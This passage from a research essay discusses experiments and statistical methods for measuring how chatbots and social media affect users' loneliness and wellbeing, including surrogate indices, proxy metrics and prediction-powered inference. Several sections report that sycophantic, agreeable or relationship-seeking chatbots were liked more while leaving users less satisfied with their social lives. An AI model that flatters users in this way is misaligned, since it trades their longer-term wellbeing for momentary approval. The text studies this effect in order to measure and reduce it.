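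The sample also consisted of people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone whose job depends on a chatbot would probably refuse, and so might someone who regards it as their closest friend. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the users who depend on AI most. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish, and the result is not favorable to its product.

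Participants in a medical trial often don't know whether they are taking a drug or a dummy pill, which prevents their expectations from favouring one group. People who stop using ChatGPT for two weeks know they have stopped, so their beliefs about AI can affect their answers. Zhao and colleagues asked the comparison group to give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem, since both groups were then in an experiment about giving up AI. Participants' emotional state also didn't change, which is mild evidence against this bias, because people who wanted to give a pleasing answer would probably have reported better moods as well as less loneliness.

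Withdrawal experiments with social media share these weaknesses. The best known is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), they assigned 580 people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 others. Those who deactivated reported better subjective wellbeing and spent more time offline, socialising and watching television. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

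In research published in 2026, a larger team led by Allcott tested how deactivating Facebook and Instagram affected users' emotional state. Zhao and colleagues modelled their comparison group on that work and cite both experiments as evidence that a break from social media can improve wellbeing. In the AI experiment, withdrawing the product reduced loneliness but had no measurable effect on emotional state. The products may affect people differently, or the AI experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on emotions. In all these experiments, people who chose to use a product became better off on some measure without it, so regular use was a poor sign of benefit.

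### Assigning or altering a chatbot

Researchers can also assign people to start using a chatbot. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

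The journal group is a better comparison than a group with nothing to do, because journal writers also have a daily task and may expect it to help. A difference between them and the chatbot group is therefore less likely to come from expectations alone. Earlier research by Dunn and others found that people feel connection and positive emotion immediately after talking to a chatbot, but those feelings would have been a poor guide to loneliness after two weeks.

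Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks. They found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group and no adjustment for earlier answers, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, so the result rules out a large effect but not one like Zhao and colleagues'. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a much larger four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, in which the conversations could make people feel better about the exchange but might also leave them lonelier.

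A comparison inside an experiment can still lack random assignment, as in the four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. Researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different types of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. Those who used the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. If time spent is a sign of liking, then greater liking tended to go with lower wellbeing later. But this finding has the same weakness as one from a panel study, because usage was not randomly assigned.

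Altering a chatbot avoids some of the difficulties of removing it, because participants need not know which version they have. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) added or subtracted a pattern in one model's internal activity to produce five levels of relationship-seeking behaviour. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

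In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the lead was only 4 points. Attachment grew, though, and users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their wellbeing did not improve, as the difference in emotional health at the end was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD, which rules out all but a very small average effect. Immediate liking was therefore a poor guide to wellbeing, and it also overstated how much people would like the same chatbot a month later.

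Kirk and colleagues also tested a behavioural sign of attachment by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. The 44% who did so had reported much more sadness about conversations ending (66 points against 36). This suggests that saying goodbye can indicate attachment, but it evidently did not mean the same thing in every group. Goodbyes were also common among users of the coldest version, 16% of whom felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

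People randomly assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those assigned to discuss politics, although they had liked the chatbot more at first. Emotional conversations may have done harm, or political ones may have done good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. The political group did better than those people, and the emotional group did about the same. However, people were not randomly assigned to the single-conversation study, so this comparison is only suggestive.

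The conflict between liking a chatbot and later wellbeing is clearer when the chatbot is sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot that agreed with them, challenged them or stayed neutral, without knowing which version they had, and the rest had no chatbot. After each conversation, users of the agreeable version felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and found their chatbot more helpful. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose the agreeable one.

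Over the three weeks, users of the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with other people as before, so a log of their social activity would not have revealed the difference. Emotional wellbeing did not differ between users of the two versions. A company that tracked only approval and mood would have seen that users liked the chatbot, but would have missed their lower satisfaction with social interactions.

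Participants' expectations are less likely to have affected this result than Zhao and colleagues', because participants did not know which version of the chatbot they had. Drop-out also did not differ significantly between the chatbots. However, Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome. They also chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreement is most likely to do harm in such cases, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

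### Longer use, other people and single features

Most of these experiments lasted two to four weeks. The benefits of a break may grow as people rebuild old habits or fade as the novelty wears off, and a trial this short can't show which without further assumptions.

Giving up a product also doesn't simply reverse the effects of starting it. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, imagines a teenager who has learned from years of social media to compare herself constantly with others. Three weeks away may do little to change that habit, so the experiment would show a small effect even if joining had done considerable harm. To measure the harm directly, researchers would need teenagers who had never used social media. For AI, Zhao and colleagues argue in favor of withdrawal experiments, because these can include people who have already built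 a chatbot into their lives. Trials that introduce people to a chatbot can include only new users, who are becoming scarce. Introduction trials are better suited to decisions about whether to start using a product, and withdrawal trials to decisions about whether to stop.

Felton's main objection is that these trials miss the effects of mass use. In a typical social media trial, one person leaves and almost everyone they know stays. But mass use can also affect people who have never joined. They may see the same content through friends, catch other people's low moods or miss invitations that go out only online. Schools and other institutions may also adapt to widespread use. Suppose these changes lower everyone's wellbeing by 0.20 SD, and using the app lowers a user's own wellbeing by another 0.05 SD. Removing one person from the app would show a benefit of 0.05 SD, but if everybody left,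 the benefit would be 0.25 SD.

The college students who wanted payment to quit TikTok by themselves would have paid to have everyone off it, which shows that this difference can be real. Felton concludes that small effects in existing trials are poor evidence against the claim that social media has caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, but does not conclude that the claim is true. These trials are still useful to a person deciding whether to quit, or a parent deciding about one child. To inform a policy, researchers could assign whole groups, such as schools, to change together. Felton suggests that such trials could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI. Zhao and colleagues' results hint at effects on other people, because some participants turned to family and coworkers for help. Nobody measured whether those relatives and coworkers enjoyed the extra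 conversation or found it a burden.

Removing a whole product also shows little about which part of it to change. Suppose a chatbot's help with daily tasks raises users' wellbeing by 0.10 SD, while its flattery lowers it by 0.15 SD. A withdrawal experiment would show that people are 0.05 SD better off without the chatbot, but not that they would be 0.15 SD better off keeping it without the flattery. To find that out, a company would have to keep the chatbot running and remove the flattery for a random half of its users.

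## Predicting long-term effects from short-term measures

A company that removes flattery for half of its users will want to know the effect within weeks, but life satisfaction may take months to change. Product teams have the same problem with business outcomes. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms typically run experiments for three days to three months, while the results they care about most take quarters or years to appear. Teams therefore use short-term measures, called surrogates, to predict long-term effects.

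### Why a good predictor can be a bad surrogate

A measure of product use can predict wellbeing without affecting it, just as coffee drinking could predict pancreatic cancer without causing it. Suppose half of an app's users have many friends, exchange messages for 60 minutes a day and rate their lives at 8 out of 10. The other half have few friends, exchange messages for 20 minutes and rate their lives at 6. Across all users, each extra minute of messaging is associated with 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05 more points of life satisfaction. New notifications then lead everyone to spend 10 more minutes a day on messages. An analyst who uses minutes as a surrogate for satisfaction will predict a gain of 0.5 points. But if friendship explains both the messaging and the satisfaction, the actual gain is zero. If the notifications also disturb people's sleep and lower their satisfaction by 0.1 points, the analyst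 will have predicted a gain when the effect was a loss.

Statisticians call this kind of wrong sign the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate tend to have a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The classic case comes from heart medicine. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so many doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two thirds of the deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, so the drugs probably provoked fatal rhythms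 in some patients even though they suppressed the extra beats.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that once researchers know a person's score on a surrogate, knowing whether that person received the treatment should not help them predict the outcome. For extra heartbeats to meet this condition in CAST, patients with equally few of them would have had to face the same risk of death whether or not they took a drug.

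The messaging example breaks Prentice's condition in two ways. Notifications affect life satisfaction through sleep, a route that bypasses messaging, and friendship influences both the surrogate and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden common cause like friendship can make a surrogate unreliable even when the treatment affects the outcome only through that surrogate. Estimates then overstate the long-term effect.

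A surrogate can also miss a benefit. Lecture slides from the University of Washington on failed surrogates include cases where the treatment works in a way the surrogate does not measure. A chatbot feature that helped people sleep might improve their lives without making them less lonely, so a team that measured only loneliness would drop it.

### The surrogate index

Several short-term measures together are more likely to meet Prentice's condition than one alone, because they cover more of the routes from treatment to outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to combine them using two sets of data. One is a short experiment, which records who received the treatment and how they scored on the short-term measures. The other contains the same short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. The method then has three steps:

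1. In the second dataset, fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures and from people's earlier characteristics, such as age.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's average. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

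Suppose a company wants to know how removing flattery will affect life satisfaction a year later. From earlier data, it finds that each SD of loneliness at four weeks goes with 0.4 points less life satisfaction after a year, and each weekly hour with friends goes with 0.1 points more. In a four-week experiment, removing flattery lowers loneliness by 0.10 SD and adds half an hour with friends. The predicted effect is:

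(−0.4 × −0.10) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.09 points

The weights come from the earlier data, so the team does not have to decide by hand how much an hour with friends counts.

This estimate is correct only under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing except the treatment differs systematically between the experimental groups. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: the short-term measures, taken together, meet Prentice's condition.
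- Comparability: people with the same short-term scores and characteristics have the same long-term prospects in both datasets.

Researchers cannot test the assumptions with the two datasets, because neither dataset includes anyone whose treatment and long-term outcome are both known. The comparability assumption is easy to overlook. Athey and colleagues illustrate it with clicks on advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, clicks probably predicted purchases, but a clickbait advertisement can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would remove some of the error.

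Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme from the 1980s with nine years of results. In Riverside, 5,445 welfare recipients took part in a randomised trial, and the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them with a formula fitted to 13,725 people in three other places.

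| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

The average effect over the first six quarters was almost twice the nine-year average, because the early gains later faded. The index predicted the nine-year average almost correctly, seven and a half years before the full results were available.

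But the index from a single quarter was badly wrong, and its standard error did not reflect the problem. The margin of error was about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below 6.4. A standard error measures chance variation in the data and leaves out errors from a false assumption. Platform staff told Sigerson and colleagues that a precise estimate can badly damage trust when later results contradict it.

The test was also easier than a wellbeing test would be. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so the researchers had already observed a sixth of the outcome. They also used early employment to help predict long-term employment, whereas a company would often have to predict a feeling from behaviour. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers don't have to defend the assumptions anew in each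 study.

Product changes raise a further difficulty because they usually stay in place. Job training ends, but a chatbot made more flattering is still flattering people in month six, and measures from week two cannot capture the effects of that later flattery. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method by estimating how behaviour in each period leads to behaviour in the next while the treatment continues. In two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with simpler forecasts.

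### How sample size changes the best proxy

A company with many past experiments can also use them to choose a proxy. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) defines a proxy's quality as the correlation, across experiments, between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome, because a team acts on the first but cares about the second.

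Let N be an experiment's true effect on the outcome and P its true effect on the proxy. The team observes P plus random noise. The noise is unrelated to N, so it adds nothing to the covariance and only increases the variance of the measured effect:

quality = Cov(N, P) ÷ √(Var(N) × (Var(P) + noise variance))

Dividing the top and bottom by √(Var(N) × Var(P)) gives:

quality = ρ ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ Var(P))

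Here ρ is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. In the messaging example, ρ could be zero even if the proxy and the outcome were highly correlated across users. The noise ratio is the noise variance divided by Var(P), so it is low for a proxy that product changes move easily. Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users.

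Suppose a team can choose between survey A, which tracks the outcome closely but is noisy, and log B, which tracks it loosely but is precise. If the effects follow bell curves centred on zero, a measure's quality also determines how often the measured effect has the same sign as the true one.

| Proxy | Users | ρ | Noise ratio | Quality | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | Original number | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 60% |
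| Log B | Original number | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 65% |
| Survey A | 16 times as many | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 76% |
| Log B | 16 times as many | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 67% |

The team should use the log in the smaller experiment, although the survey is more valid. With sixteen times as many users, the team should use the survey. The two measures are equally good at about 3.2 times the original number of users. Adding users hardly improves the log, because its quality can never exceed its ρ of 0.5.

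Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the formula to 307 tests of a recommendation system, most of them with millions of users. They combined three short-term metrics and let the weights depend on the size of each test. In larger tests, more weight went to a metric that was noisier but more closely related to the long-term outcome. The combination had a quality of 0.30 on held-out tests, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. One metric that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction scored only 0.03.

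A quality of 0.30 is modest. A team that acted on every result, however small, would choose the right direction about 60% of the time, though most teams wait for a statistically significant result. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, finds a similar dependence on sample size when an experiment measures both the proxy and the long-term outcome. The larger the experiment, the more weight the long-term outcome should get.

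Applying the formula to wellbeing requires a value for ρ, and nobody has published one for daily return visits. It would be negative if the changes that most increase return visits also tend to make people lonelier. A larger sample would then make the team more confident in the wrong decision.

### When shared error helps to choose a proxy

Estimating ρ from past experiments is difficult because researchers usually measure the proxy and the outcome on the same people. If chance puts more keen customers in the treatment group, clicks and purchases will both look higher there, even if the treatment did nothing. Across many experiments, this shared error makes clicks appear to track purchases. The covariance between measured effects is therefore the sum of two parts:

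observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors

Researchers at several large platforms have developed ways to subtract the second part. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, an October paper from the fashion retailer Zalando, Provenzano (2026) accepts that this gives a better estimate of the true relationship but finds that it can worsen the ranking of proxies.

Provenzano's example compares two proxies. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and an error covariance of 1.0, so its observed covariance is 2.0. Proxy B has a true covariance of 0.8 and an error covariance of 0.4, so its observed covariance is 1.2. A is the better proxy, and it leads by 0.8. Subtracting the error covariances gives the correct values of 1.0 and 0.8, but it cuts A's lead to 0.2, and the uncertainty from having few experiments does not shrink. Ranking the two as reliably as before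 would require a standard error four times smaller, which takes sixteen times as many experiments.

The argument works only if the better proxies also share more error with the outcome. To test this, Provenzano split the customers in each of 262 experiments into random halves, then measured the experiment's effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other, so that the two estimates shared no error. Among 69 candidate proxies, those with more shared error also tended to show closer agreement between the halves, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on the same experiments, the uncorrected method ordered a pair of proxies correctly 82% of the time, and the most aggressive correction did so 64% of the time. A mild correction that left the shared error in place did best, at 85%.

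This partly supports using correlations across people, since shared error largely reflects how closely two metrics are related from one customer to the next. At Zalando, that relationship helped predict which metrics would move together when the company changed something, but it may be a poor predictor elsewhere. For example, people who click more usually buy more, but clickbait raises clicks and can lower purchases. When Provenzano simulated data without shared error, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%, below that of almost all the corrected methods.

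There is good reason to expect proxies for wellbeing to mislead. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used agreeable chatbots liked the conversations more but became less satisfied with their social lives. The chatbots had these opposite effects regardless of how liking and satisfaction are related across users in general. A company should run the split-half check on its own experiments before it trusts an uncorrected ranking. It should also evaluate the chosen proxy on different people from those used to choose it. When Provenzano used the same customers to make each decision and to score it, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562.

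### How often early results reverse

Early results usually have the same sign as long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues reported in August 2026 on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants did not consider reversals common, and they thought published research exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

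The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days, for 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. The predictions and results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched them 79% of the time. About 86.5% of the predictions were not significant. If these shares are exact, the 7.5-point gap between them limits agreement to 92.5%, slightly below the reported figure.

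Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on two-week predictions, 79% also had a significantly positive result after two months. These launches would have included only 65% of the changes that succeeded at two months, but none that turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed successes (1 ÷ 0.65). Shorter tests would allow up to four times as many experiments, so the faster method is probably better for the company.

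These tests used early values of a metric to predict the average of the same metric over 63 days, and the first 14 days make up 22% of that average. Agreement between the two-week and two-month values is therefore good evidence that the metric is fairly stable. It is weaker evidence about what happens after a year, and it does not show that one kind of measure can stand in for another.

Effects can also change in size without changing sign. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could more than double between two months and one year. Workshop participants estimated that a change to a social media feed takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it will be less than 30%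 of that size after a two-week test.

The clearest reversals involve the quality of what people see. Sigerson and colleagues describe three, two of which Cunningham and colleagues had also documented:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking, including those against clickbait | After one month, posts viewed rose by about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
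| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

An experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggests how such reversals happen. When Microsoft deliberately showed worse results, people put more effort into refining their searches, which raised activity. But they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Clickbait could work similarly, with each headline getting a click while readers slowly learn that the feed wastes their time. The workshop also identified reversals in pricing experiments and in games that push players to spend so much that they eventually leave.

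A company that judged these changes by early activity would have kept the clickbait and the extra notifications. Reversals may be rare among all product changes, but they are more common among changes to content quality, which are among the most likely to affect wellbeing.

Reversals may also be less rare than they seem. Platforms usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, especially when they are harmful, so long-running experiments are not a representative sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. In the Facebook ranking experiment, the harm to activity was not visible after one month, and a comparison that stopped at 63 days might have missed it too.

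The participants preferred surrogates based on experiments to those based on differences between users, because a factor such as free time can raise use both now and later. In a 21-month Pandora experiment, various methods that relied on such differences often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Even a surrogate based on experiments may work only for changes similar to those tested. For example, a team might find that use after 7 days has predicted use after 60 days, then start sending a notification every seventh day. This would break the causal link in the way Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

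### What a test against wellbeing would need

In all of the product research above, the long-term outcome is continued use, revenue or something close to them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checks a surrogate index for The Boston Globe against 18 months of newspaper revenue. Retentive Relevance, Meta's survey question about returning, predicted return visits. Even in the three reversals, the later result was a change in how much people used the product. Facebook's notification experiment shows that sending fewer notifications can benefit the company, but not whether anyone slept better or felt less bothered by their phone.

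Nobody seems to have published a validation of a digital product surrogate against later wellbeing, although one may exist inside a company or in a specialised literature. The closest evidence comes from trials such as the one by Kirk and colleagues, which compared early liking for a chatbot with later emotional health. But that trial tested only one kind of change, and estimating ρ requires many trials.

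Each experiment would have to measure the candidate proxies early and scores on a wellbeing scale months later in the same randomly assigned groups, including people who had stopped using the product. Researchers would also have to fix each experiment's length in advance, so that teams could not stop the ones going badly early. According to Sigerson and colleagues, estimating a surrogate index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and usually many more for a precise estimate.

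The number of answers is the main obstacle. Suppose the true effects of product changes on life satisfaction vary between experiments with an SD of 0.02, measured in units of the spread between people. With 5,000 answers in each of two groups, chance adds an error of about the same size:

√(2 ÷ 5,000) = 0.02 SD

Half of the variation between measured effects would then be noise, much less than in Provenzano's archive, where noise made up about 90% of the variation in the long-term outcome. A hundred such experiments would require a million answers, or 20 million invitations at a reply rate of 5%. Few university researchers could manage this, but the largest platforms could over a few years, since Facebook surveyed 100,000 people for a single comparison in 2018.

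Withdrawal experiments could measure wellbeing outcomes with fewer people, because giving up a product tends to have a larger effect than a change in ranking. If effects varied by 0.10 SD, 200 answers per group would give the same balance of signal and noise. But a proxy that predicts the effects of quitting a chatbot may not predict the effects of making it less flattering. To find out, a company would have to withhold individual changes from a random group of users for a year, then ask both groups about their lives.

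## Combining cheap and costly measures in one decision

Few companies can survey enough people for every decision, but they can combine a small survey with usage logs. They compute a score for every user from the logs, then use the survey to estimate how wrong the score is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with any prediction model, however inaccurate, and still get a valid margin of error.

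### Correcting a score with a survey

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know how lonely its users are on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. A model predicts each user's score from their conversations, and a random sample of 2,000 users answer the question themselves. With invented numbers, the method has three steps:

1. Average the predictions for all users. The result is 4.0.
2. Average the model's error among the 2,000 people who answered. Their predictions average 4.1 and their answers average 4.5, so the model is too low by 0.4.
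3. Add the two figures, which gives 4.4.

The survey alone would have given 4.5. The corrected figure is lower because the sample happened to contain people whose predictions were slightly higher than the average user's. The second step removes the model's bias from the result, even when that bias is large. By contrast, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) warn in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that treating predictions as real answers produces too many false positives.

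A more general version lets the company decide how much weight, λ, to give the predictions:

estimate = average answer + λ × (average prediction for all users − average prediction for those surveyed)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator, and λ = 0 uses the survey alone. Full weight can make the estimate less precise than the survey alone. If predictions vary as much as answers do and the two have a correlation of only 0.2, full weight multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.2) = 1.6, so 2,000 answers give only as much precision as 1,250 would without the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing the weight from the data, and here it would choose about 0.2.

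With the best weight and a vast number of predictions, the variance falls by the factor 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. The 2,000 answers are then worth 2,000 ÷ (1 − r²):

| r | Variance that remains | Answers the result is worth | Extra answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 2,083 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2,667 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 3,922 | 1,922 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 10,526 | 8,526 |

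One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 for its predicted survey answers. At that correlation, the model saves the company only about $400 if each answer costs $5. The number of answers saved is a useful way to compare cheap scores, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) applies the same idea to automatic metrics that stand in for human judgements.

To compare two versions of a product, the company makes the correction separately in each group. If an update makes people sound more cheerful without making them feel better, the model's error will be larger in the updated group, and the correction will remove that error. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,400 answers per group without predictions, about 6,100 if r is 0.2, and about 3,300 if r is 0.7. When the company surveys the same people before and after a change, r is the correlation between predicted and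 reported changes. Chen and colleagues note that this correlation can differ greatly from the correlation between people.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the model's average error is the same for people who answer as for all users. Suppose only 10% of users reply, and the model scores them 0.4 points too low but scores the rest, who are lonelier than they sound, 0.7 points too low. The true average is 4.0 + (0.1 × 0.4) + (0.9 × 0.7) = 4.67, but the company will estimate 4.4 however many users it invites.

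Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, point out that a survey without predictions is biased in this situation too. Adding predictions can make matters worse by shrinking the margin of error around the wrong figure. Reweighting the answers helps only with differences that appear in the company's records, and only if every kind of user has some chance of replying.

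A company can also underestimate its model's errors if it uses the same answers to train the model and to correct it, because the model fits those answers unusually well. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicts house prices from satellite images. When they reused the training data, the margins of error were too narrow to include the true value as often as they should. A company can avoid this problem by splitting the answers into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others.

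Predictions also have to exist for everyone. A model that scores conversations cannot make predictions for people who have stopped using the chatbot, and they may be the people an update harmed. Finally, weak predictions don't improve very small surveys. For data that follow bell curves, the correlation has to exceed 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of answers. At r = 0.2, the predictions help only if there are at least 28 answers.

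### A role for each class of signal

Prediction-powered inference combines measures of the same thing. Minutes of use and life satisfaction are different things, so a company can't merge them this way. It can give each kind of measure a job that matches its strengths:

| Role | Signals | Timing | Why they suit the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Behavioural logs, thumbs-down clicks, computed distress scores | Every day, for all users | Coverage and sensitivity |
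| Launch test | Item surveys and narrow questionnaires in random groups | A few weeks for each change | Sensitivity, and random assignment shows the cause |
| Periodic audit | Wellbeing scales for a random sample, including former users | Every few months | Validity and resistance to optimisation |
| Final check | Wellbeing scales in a long experiment | A year or more | Response to real causes |

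A measure with low validity can still serve as an alarm, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. If use at three in the morning doubles, somebody should find out why, even though the cause may be harmless, such as a football tournament. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that users are well, since people can become lonelier without using the product differently.

A launch test has to finish before the next version is ready, so it works best with questions close to the product, such as whether people regretted their last session. The periodic audit checks that these quicker measures still track wellbeing, and its answers can be used to correct computed scores. The audit stays useful only if nobody trains a model on its questions or pays staff for improving the results. A long experiment is too slow for most single changes, so it is better suited to measuring the combined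 effect of many changes, or the effect of one that would be hard to reverse.

A company can also use controls such as "see less like this" simply to do what the person asked. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that most users never touch the setting.

### A worked decision about a chatbot update

The figures in this example are invented. A company gives a chatbot update to a random half of its test users for two weeks. Compared with the old version, minutes of use rise by 4% and thumbs-up clicks by 2%, and the share of conversations that a classifier flags for distress does not change. The company also sends a loneliness questionnaire, which 2,000 people in each group answer. Users of the update score 0.03 SD lonelier on average. The standard error is √(2 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.032 SD, so the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.09 SD and includes zero.

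If the test is large enough to rule out chance, the company can conclude that the update made people use the chatbot more and click thumbs-up more often, but not that they liked the answers better. Thumbs-up clicks rose less than minutes of use did, so users gave about 2% fewer thumbs-up per minute (1.02 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.98).

The flat number of distress flags is only weak evidence that distress didn't rise. When a problem is rare, most flags can be false alarms, so even a 20% rise in distressed conversations might not show on a chart.

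The loneliness result doesn't show whether the update is harmful or safe. The data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a rise in loneliness of 0.09 SD, almost as large as the fall that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks. Predictions with a correlation of 0.2 would hardly narrow this interval, and even with a correlation of 0.7 it would run from about −0.01 to 0.07.

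The company needs to base its decision on a limit it set before seeing the results. Suppose it had decided not to launch anything that might raise loneliness by more than 0.05 SD. The upper end of the interval is above that limit, so the update does not pass. The growth in minutes cannot make up for this, because no published work shows that changes that raise minutes also tend to reduce loneliness.

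| What the company could buy next | People needed per group | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Another month of minutes and thumbs-up clicks | None to survey | Whether the rise in use lasts |
| A loneliness survey of users who were already lonely | 180 | Whether the update makes them lonelier by 0.3 SD |
| A larger loneliness survey of all users | 6,400 | Whether the average rise is below 0.05 SD |
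| The same survey, adjusted for answers from before the update | 3,300, if the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7 | Whether the average rise is below 0.05 SD |

The survey of lonely users is the best one to buy first. If a tenth of users account for the whole average rise in loneliness, their own loneliness rose by 0.3 SD, which a small survey can detect. The company has to identify lonely users from answers given before the update, since the update may have changed who is lonely. If the survey finds no such effect, a smaller harm spread across all users is still possible, and the company needs the larger survey to check for it. Adjusting for earlier answers saves money only if those answers already exist, for example from a regular audit. Otherwise, surveying 3,300 people twice costs about as much as surveying 6,400 once.

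In the meantime, the company should keep the two groups apart. If it launches the update to everyone before the answers come in, it loses the comparison it needs to interpret them.

### A trial that measured behaviour and wellbeing together

Researchers outside the platforms have run a test of this kind on social media. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, the extension changed the order or content of their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The extension recorded time spent, and participants completed surveys before the changes, just before the election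 and in January.

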